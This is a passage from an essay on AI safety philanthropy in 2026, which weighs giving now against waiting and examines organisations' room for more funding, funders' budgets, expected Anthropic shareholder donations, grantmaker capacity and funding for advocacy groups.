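With *v* = 1.4, *w* = 2 and a 5% return, waiting is better unless the chance of being too late is above one-third. If next year's opportunities are no better than today's, a 5% chance is enough to favour giving now.

Small changes in such guesses can have large effects. In the $6 million example, the last dollar granted does 1.4 units of good. If the grantmaker decides that a dollar saved would do 1.6 units after allowing for delay, A's grant falls to $1.4 million, B's falls to $1.6 million, and C gets nothing because its project does only 1.5 units of good per dollar. The grantmaker then saves half of the $6 million for next year.

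GiveWell made a similar comparison when it decided in 2021 to hold back about $110 million. It expected to find uses for the money soon that were several times better than cash transfers, and thought it would lose little by waiting. Even if opportunities lost 10% of their value every year, which it thought implausibly fast, one five times as good as cash transfers would remain better than them for more than 15 years. GiveWell planned to hold only money from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and to pass on other donations as usual. But each new donation still let GiveWell hold back more of Open Philanthropy's money, so the donation would have its real effect only when GiveWell spent the last of the savings. GiveWell expected to start drawing them down in 2023.

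The surplus disappeared much sooner. By July 2022 GiveWell expected to find up to about $750 million of opportunities at least six times as good as cash transfers, but to receive only $500 million to $600 million. Financial markets had fallen, and Open Philanthropy had cut its planned contribution from $500 million to $350 million. GiveWell raised its bar from about six times as good as cash transfers to about ten times. It had also held back much less than the planned $110 million, because it had miscalculated its income and spending.

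Holding the money worked out well, since a dollar that might have gone to a 5x programme in 2021 could go to a 10x programme in 2022. This was partly luck, because GiveWell had correctly predicted that its researchers would find more to fund but hadn't foreseen the fall in donations. It had expected to hold back about another $130 million at the end of 2022. Donors who stopped giving because GiveWell seemed to have too much money would have done so just before it ran short.

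Delay probably does much more harm in AI safety. A child who needs a bed net next year will benefit from it about as much as a child does today, but a test for a new AI model is of little use after the model's successor has come out. Muehlhauser wrote that many employees of leading AI companies increasingly expect AI to automate AI research fully within a year or two. If they are right, *p* is high for any project that needs several years to produce results. Waiting can still make sense when nobody has investigated a group properly, or when the only project on offer is weak. But a grantmaker who waits should be able to say what they expect to learn or find, and when.

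Expecting much more funding later is another reason to give sooner. *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (Kaufman, December 2025) considered how much to give before Anthropic employees could donate large parts of their wealth. If other people will give a charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year, a donor with $200,000 can bring the totals to $1.2 million and $10 million by giving it all now, or to $1.1 million and $10.1 million by giving half each year. The second $100,000 therefore increases the charity's funding by 9% if given this year, but by only 1% if given next year. If a 1% increase does the same amount of good in either year, that money does about nine times as much good now.

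A group short of mentors often can't turn a sudden 9% increase in funding into 9% more work. Kaufman, who has run a biosecurity programme and found that expanding it took time, thought the best early gifts would help organizations prepare to use later ones. An early gift could, for example, pay for a manager a year before the large donations arrive. Kaufman wished he had given more to 80,000 Hours before Open Philanthropy began funding it.

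He also listed ways the reasoning could go wrong. Anthropic might fail, its employees might have to wait a long time to sell their shares, or they might want to support different things. The argument also doesn't apply well to METR, which won't accept their money. A donor who wants to give to both FAR.AI and METR might give to FAR.AI now and save some money for METR next year, unless METR has an urgent need.

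### Signs that room has run out

Unspent grants are the easiest sign to check. Suppose a group received $2 million in January to pay eight new researchers for a year. By September it has hired three, which commits $750,000 and leaves $1.25 million. Unless five more people are about to accept offers, the funder should give the group more time to spend this grant before making another. But an unspent balance on a multi-year grant may be what the funder planned.

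A group under pressure to spend may also lower its hiring standards. The grantmaker can ask how its latest hires compare with the best candidates it rejected a year earlier, and whether their supervisors would hire them again. A lower standard isn't always a mistake, since some groups used to turn away people who would have done well. But if mentors are spending twice as long as they expected correcting new hires' work, the last few hires may be reducing what the group achieves.

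A third warning sign is a project without an owner. For each project in a proposal, the group should be able to name the person who will lead it and say what that person will give up to make time. If one researcher is listed as leading four new projects, the budget probably covers more than the group can do. A proposal may also list the leader as "to be hired". Many of the projects that Muehlhauser's team creates begin this way. The funder needs to pay only for the search until someone accepts the job.

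## Judging whether AI safety as a whole can use more money

Many donors choose a cause before they choose an organization, and neglectedness is one of their main criteria. They reason that if a cause receives little money for its size, donors have funded only its best projects so far, and the next dollar will do a lot of good. In one common model, every doubling of a cause's resources does the same amount of good. A dollar then does ten times as much good when a cause receives $50 million a year as when it receives $500 million.

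This argument leaves out a step. Money reaches a cause through organizations, and each of them may be close to its limit this year. Suppose a donor wants to add $100 million to a cause in which five groups spend $50 million a year between them. (The figures are invented.)

| Group | Yearly budget | Extra it can use well this year | What stops it from using more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research group | $10 million | $1 million | Its mentors have no time for more newcomers |
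| Evaluator | $15 million | $4 million | Good engineers take months to hire |
| Fellowship | $10 million | $1.5 million | Few more mentors will take part |
| Policy institute | $10 million | $1 million | Nobody can manage a second team |
| Campaign group | $5 million | $5 million | More advertising would reach the same people again |
| All five | $50 million | $12.5 million | |

The donor can place only an eighth of the $100 million this year, even though the cause is badly neglected. But if the groups' combined budget keeps growing by 25% a year, roughly the long-run rate of the Against Malaria Foundation and GiveDirectly, they will use $263 million more over five years than if they had stayed the same size. The donor's money would then run out early in the fourth year. If two new groups also start each year with $2 million each and grow at the same rate, the new groups will use another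 $84 million over the five years.

New groups, training and better management can therefore restore the argument from neglectedness for a donor who can wait. They help much less if the important work has to happen soon, because only $54 million of the $347 million of extra room in this example comes in the first two years.

Adding up each group's room for more funding can also count the same people twice. If the research group and the evaluator both plan to hire the same two senior researchers, at least one of them will have less room than it thinks. A grantmaker who wants a total for the field should ask each group whom it hopes to hire, then look for repeated names.

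### How much money funders have in 2026

AI safety is much less short of money than it was in 2025. The table shows funders' AI safety grants in millions of dollars and how many staff they have working on AI safety. Most figures date from August 2026, but the 2026 totals for the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Manifund are from November. Macroscopic Ventures is a Swiss nonprofit that funds work on AI misuse and on cooperation between AI systems.

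| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 | 70 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 | 13 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | 2 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 100 | 8 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | 8 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 20 | 2 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 | 1 |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 541 | 1,816 | 107 |

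Some of these numbers are little more than guesses. Longview's 2026 figure is simply double what it moved in the first half of the year. The OpenAI Foundation plans to give $1 billion across all its causes, and the $250 million counted here is an estimate of AI safety's share. The total also counts some money twice. A separate mid-2026 estimate, based on a narrower definition of AI safety, put the year's giving to nonprofits at $1.6 billion, including about $1.2 billion from Coefficient Giving.

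Even $1.6 billion is a lot for a field of this size. Extending the September 2025 count at its past growth rate gives about 1,400 full-time equivalents by May 2026. At the $320,000 that Forethought budgeted for each additional person, employing all of them for a year would cost about $450 million. Many of them work for companies or governments and don't need grants. Unless the count missed most of the field, much of the money must be going to compute, advertising, reserves or work in later years.

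For example, Coefficient Giving awarded Redwood Research $36.6 million in November 2025, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Redwood had ten people in the count two months earlier, and at $320,000 each they would cost $3.2 million a year. The grant probably covers several years, a big expansion, large compute bills or some combination of these. So the amount funders give in 2026 is a poor guide to how much groups can use that year.

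### What Anthropic's shareholders may give

Far more money may be coming. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 18 November 2026, at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three sources of charitable money. The first two values below use the 23 November closing price of $87.64, and the third uses the $83 offer price.

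| Source | Approximate value | When large gifts could start |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which holds 5% of the company | $74 billion | Anthropic has given no timetable |
| Shares pledged by employees, plus Anthropic's matching shares | $70 billion | Mostly spring 2027 |
| The seven founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | $112 billion | Some in spring 2027, the rest by November 2027 |

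The founders can withdraw their pledges, and they haven't decided how much to give, when or to whom. The pledges' values also change with the share price, which opened at $111.50 on the first day of trading and had fallen by more than a fifth by 23 November.

All of this money is for charity in general. Anthropic's recent commitments include $50 million for nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area, and Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, found that global health and animal welfare groups were also preparing for gifts. GiveDirectly, for example, had increased its investment so that it could supply many more of the $15 phones that poor households use to receive its payments. This is sensible, because a shortage of phones would otherwise limit how quickly GiveDirectly could spend a windfall.

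The mid-2026 estimate of AI safety giving also guessed how much of Anthropic's value would eventually go to good AI safety work. It assumed that the founders owned 10% of the company and would spend 17% of that on such work. Staff owned about 25% and would spend 14% of theirs on it. Outside investors owned the other 65% or so, but only 5% of their holding belonged to people who fund AI safety, and 70% of that would go to good work. Together:

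10% × 17% + 25% × 14% + 65% × 5% × 70% ≈ 7.5%

The estimate rounds this down to 7%, or $105 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its author called the inputs quick guesses and told readers not to defer to them. The staff's part, about $52 billion, looks too high. The shares that employees have pledged and the company's match were worth about $66 billion at the offer price, so nearly four-fifths of that would have to go to good AI safety work, unless employees also give many shares they haven't pledged.

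How would $105 billion compare with what the field could spend? If yearly spending starts at *S* and is multiplied by *g* each year, while savings are multiplied by *r*, a donor who wanted to pay for all future spending would need to set aside

*S* / ln(*r*/*g*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The mid-2026 estimate takes *S* as $1.5 billion, *g* as 1.6 and *r* as 2, which gives $6.7 billion. But this depends heavily on savings doubling every year. If they grow by 70% a year, the answer is about $25 billion. With an ordinary return of 5%, no sum would last forever, but about $26 billion would cover five years.

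Even $26 billion is only a quarter of $105 billion, and spending growth of 60% a year is far above Gleave's 10–30%. If a tenth of the guessed amount arrived, it would pay for more than three years of growth at 60% without any other donor. So AI safety nonprofits as a whole would probably run short of people well before they ran short of Anthropic money. Donors could spend much more on compute, if they can make large purchases of it.

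The money may be slow to reach AI safety groups, however. Many employees are likely to put shares into donor-advised funds, which let them take a tax deduction at once and choose charities later. The law sets no deadline for choosing, and more than a third of American accounts make no grants in a given year. The founders already have some cash. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that they sold more than 23 million shares in the offering, which would have brought in about $1.9 billion before tax and fees. If they gave 80% of that to AI safety, they would nearly match everyone else's giving to the field for 2026, but they haven't said they will.

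Forecasts for all AI-related philanthropy are no more certain. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects about $40 billion a year in new giving. As TNW points out, this is essentially a calculation by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, so the two figures are not independent forecasts. Ransohoff estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees had $370 billion for charity, and assumed that they would give away a tenth of it each year.

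A fall in AI companies' share prices would reduce much of this money at once. Even Coefficient Giving's main donors invested early in Anthropic, though they have moved that stake into a nonprofit. If a group has one large funder today and expects Anthropic employees to replace it, both may have less to give in the same year. It would be safer to hire permanent staff only with money already received.

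AI safety funding has reversed suddenly before. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, which gave away money from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, may have roughly doubled the funding available, and people left their jobs to start new organizations. That November FTX collapsed in a fraud scandal, promised grants never came, and some groups had to return money they had already received. Funding fell back to about its earlier level, but many more people now needed it, so funders became more selective. The Long-Term Future Fund, for example, raised its threshold for grants. Kaufman told Transformer that donations from legitimately earned Anthropic shares would not have to be returned even if the company failed. But a group that had already hired staff in expectation of future donations would still be in trouble.

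### Whether grantmakers are the limit

Muehlhauser, who posts on the EA Forum as lukeprog, argued in May 2026 that most of the money for AI safety was held up because only a tiny number of people were deciding where it should go. He expected each new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving to direct more than $30 million, and perhaps more than $100 million, in their first year. If Coefficient Giving hired one fewer grantmaker, he said, that money would usually stay unspent for another year.

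The benefit of such a hire is the value of spending the money a year sooner, which is less than $30 million. If grants lose a quarter of their value when they come a year late, the hire adds the equivalent of $7.5 million, which is still a lot for one salary. This also suggests that Coefficient Giving should accept a somewhat weaker candidate rather than leave a post empty. Ignoring the time they take from managers, hiring that person is better than waiting as long as their grants are less than 25% worse than those a stronger colleague would make a year later.

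Several readers asked why Coefficient Giving didn't do this. Muehlhauser replied that managers' time was also scarce, and that Coefficient Giving often finished a hiring round with too few candidates above its standard. It had extended the deadline for lack of applications, but according to a rejection email that one commenter later quoted, more than 1,500 people had applied. Both statements can be true, since most of the 1,500 may have been unsuitable. Coefficient Giving could settle the matter by saying how many finalists it would have hired with another manager.

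Scott Alexander doubted that a shortage of grantmakers was limiting AI safety funding, since he thought METR, Apollo, MATS, Tarbell and the research group Palisade could each use another $10 million. He also pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where temporary evaluators, sometimes including him, spend a month or two on applications and then direct millions of dollars. He argued that either this works and Coefficient Giving should be able to do the same, or the fund is doing harm and should stop.

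A third possibility is that quick evaluation works for well-known groups but doesn't produce new ones. Temporary evaluators can rely on a group's reputation and on other funders having already investigated it. Muehlhauser said that many of the fund's grantees had received Coefficient Giving money before, and that he knew of private information against a few of the others. He also gave several reasons why good groups may still have funding gaps, including a shortage of staff to review them.

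Alexander's five groups would not use much of the available money either. Together they would take $50 million, or about 3% of the $1.6 billion estimate for 2026. He offered them only as a quick illustration and didn't say over what period they could spend the money. An extra $10 million in a single year would more than double METR's 2024 spending, but the same amount would be much easier to use over three years. His examples are good evidence that funders leave some easy grants unmade, but a donor with several billion dollars would need many more such grants.

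### How much work there is for each grantmaker

Marcus Abramovitch, another commenter on lukeprog's post, checked the claim with arithmetic. He divided 1,400 people working on AI safety by 50 full-time grantmakers, which gives 28 people per grantmaker. If the average organization has ten people, each grantmaker has about three organizations to look after. He thought a typical grantmaker should manage many more, especially since grants to established groups such as MATS and Redwood mostly require checking the groups' plans.

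With the 107 staff in the August table, the ratio falls to 13, though some of those staff don't investigate grants. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, writing in a personal capacity, replied that 1,400 was probably too low and that the ratio was the wrong one to use, because what matters is how many people could be working on AI safety if someone found and funded them. Finding founders for missing organizations and helping them recruit and plan takes far longer than renewing a grant. Abramovitch wasn't convinced, and said that if there is plenty of money and little to spend it on, perhaps some grantmakers should do the work themselves.

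A time budget shows why they can disagree so much. Suppose a grantmaker works 40 weeks a year, a renewal takes two weeks and creating a new organization takes 20. Coefficient Giving listed 226 AI safety grants in 2025, averaging about $1.8 million. A grantmaker who only renewed grants of that size could renew 20 a year and give out about $35 million. One who only created organizations could create two a year, and would have to start each with $15 million to give out $30 million.

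Muehlhauser's forecast of more than $30 million per new hire is hard to reconcile with his statement that most of the extra staff time on his own team would go to strategy and founder search. The forecast could be right if the new organizations start very large, or if other teams spend more of their time on renewals. Either way, the amount of money granted through a founder search is a poor measure of the search's value. One excellent new group with $3 million might be worth more than ten routine renewals, but Coefficient Giving has to show that its searches produce such groups.

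Aaron Scher, commenting in July, thought this was the main question. He described four situations, depending on whether money and strong applicants were plentiful or scarce. He thought AI safety had plenty of money but few strong applicants, and that it wasn't obvious what additional grantmakers should do then. He considered founder search a reasonable answer, but suspected it was very hard and had seen no evidence that would justify confidence in it. Muehlhauser says founder search has gone well so far. Coefficient Giving could publish how many searches it has run, how much staff time they took, how many produced an organization, and how many of those organizations survived for two years.

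Another commenter, Buhl, asked why Coefficient Giving didn't investigate grants less thoroughly instead of hiring more people. The answer depends on how much harm a bad grant can do. Suppose a grantmaker can investigate 10 proposals for $1 million each carefully in a year, or 40 quickly. Good projects do 2 units of good per dollar, and each dollar not granted does 1 unit of good elsewhere. The grantmaker makes the right choice 90% of the time after a careful investigation and 70% of the time after a quick one.

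| Result of a bad grant | Gain from ten careful grants | Gain from 40 quick grants |
|---|---|---|
| It achieves nothing | 8 million units | 16 million units |
| It does 3 units of harm per dollar | 5 million units | A loss of 20 million units |

Quick decisions suit a small research grant, whose most likely failure is a paper nobody reads, better than a political campaign, which could turn a party against AI regulation. They also require 40 proposals about as promising as the first ten, and AI safety may not have that many. Julian Hazell, who makes grants at Coefficient Giving, said in June that funders were already investigating less rigorously than they had a year earlier.

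Prizes could let funders spend money with less investigation beforehand. The Ansari XPRIZE offered $10 million in 1996 for a private crewed spacecraft, and 26 teams had spent more than $100 million trying to win it by 2004. But prizes work best when anyone can see who has won, and AI safety has few results that judges could verify as easily as a spaceflight. A prize can also go unclaimed, as the Google Lunar XPRIZE did. Contestants would also need money before they won, and they might compete with existing groups for the same mentors.

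### How fast grantmaking teams have grown

The best evidence for Muehlhauser's view comes from Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team, which tripled its staff to three grant investigators in about a year. Its grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025, and the team thought the 2025 grants did about as much good per dollar as earlier ones. If the team had already been funding nearly every good project, the new grants should have been noticeably worse. But the team was judging its own choices, and most of the 2025 grants were too recent to have known results.

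Other teams have grown quickly too. Longview had six AI grantmakers in November 2025 and 13 staff on AI safety by August 2026. One estimate from early 2026 was that 30 to 60 people worldwide seriously evaluated AI safety grants, compared with the 107 staff in the August table. These counts use different definitions, so some of the apparent growth is not real, but the figures suggest that grantmaking has grown faster than Gleave's range for research groups.

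Funding has grown faster still. The funders in the table expect to give more than three times as much in 2026 as in 2025. That would average about $17 million per staff member, and $125 million for each of the OpenAI Foundation's two staff members. A team that small has to make a few very large grants or leave most grant decisions to others.

Hiring more grantmakers may leave the organizations they fund with fewer mentors. People who can tell a promising research plan from a weak one may also be able to mentor newcomers, and experienced mentors are scarce. Donors can avoid some of this competition by looking elsewhere for grantmakers. One commenter on lukeprog's post suggested recruiting people with a record of accurate forecasting, or letting many people make very small grants part-time and promoting those who choose well. The second method would also provide evidence of who is good at the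 job before anyone gives them $30 million to spend.

### Research charities and political advocacy

A shortage of grantmakers wouldn't explain why some kinds of organization have much more money than others. Some people in the field argue that research charities now have plenty of money while political advocacy groups are still short of it. Their main example is the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied the United States Congress for strong AI safety laws and closed in 2025 when its funding ran out.

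The Center's staff held more than 400 meetings with congressional offices in two years. They drafted a bill that would have required licences for the most powerful AI systems, and three offices accepted their changes to other bills. A former staff member said afterwards that nobody really knew how much difference the Center had made, because it was building relationships that might matter later. It is hard to raise money on that basis from funders who want to see results within a year or two.

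The same person blamed funders for part of the failure. By this account, less than 3% of AI safety funding went to advocacy, and AI governance had at least three researchers for every advocate. More than ten fellowships trained researchers, but none specifically trained advocates. Major funders also employed four times as many academic researchers as people with advocacy experience. Funders may therefore have been slower to recognize a good advocate than a good researcher.

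American law makes the imbalance worse. Donors can't deduct gifts to the type of nonprofit that does mostly lobbying, and many foundations and donor-advised funds can't give to it. Good Ventures, which supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money, is a private foundation, so it can't fund election campaigns and can do little to support lobbying. An individual who gives up the tax deduction can fund work that the largest funder can't. Coefficient Giving has estimated that the grants it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar Good Ventures spends on AI safety. Its wish to attract more donors could bias that estimate upward, but it also has little reason to exaggerate how weak its own last grants are.

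The Center's closure is weaker evidence of a general shortage. People who knew the funders told its former employee that the trouble was mostly specific to the Center. It had hired too quickly, put some people in jobs that didn't suit them and lacked technical expertise. Its leaders disagreed about strategy, and two of the founding team left early. The former employee came to think these mistakes mattered more than they had first seemed to. The former employee also concluded that most funders were open to advocacy but demanded unusually high quality. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had backed the Center more than once.

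Funders have some reason to be demanding, because advocacy can lock in a bad law or make AI safety a partisan issue. A weak group may also use up a congressional office's patience before a stronger group arrives. The former employee thought meetings were more likely to increase an office's interest than to exhaust its patience, and mentioned a congressman who spoke at one of the Center's events and later attended others, but one case isn't enough to tell which effect is more common.

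Advocacy's low share of funding is, by itself, weak evidence that it has room for more. If research can use $1 billion above the funding bar and advocacy can use $30 million, advocacy should receive about 3%. A funder needs to know which good advocacy proposals went unfunded and why. Campaigns can spend quickly on advertising, as MIRI and the Future of Life Institute did in 2025, so a shortage of mentors limits them less than it limits research. But a group that wants more meetings in Congress still needs people whom politicians trust, and the Center had trouble finding enough of them.

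The shortage of money for advocacy has also become less widespread since the Center closed. Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, according to Canelakes. For comparison, 3% of $1.6 billion is $48 million. MIRI received $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz after its 2025 appeal.

Groups that campaign to stop AI companies from building more powerful systems may still find it much harder to raise money than other AI safety groups. Transformer wrote that it was reasonable to suspect that PauseAI and MIRI would get little of the money from Anthropic shares, while evaluators and alignment researchers would do well. If that is right, the share sale could fill the funding gaps of many research charities while leaving the gaps of the companies' strongest critics almost unchanged.
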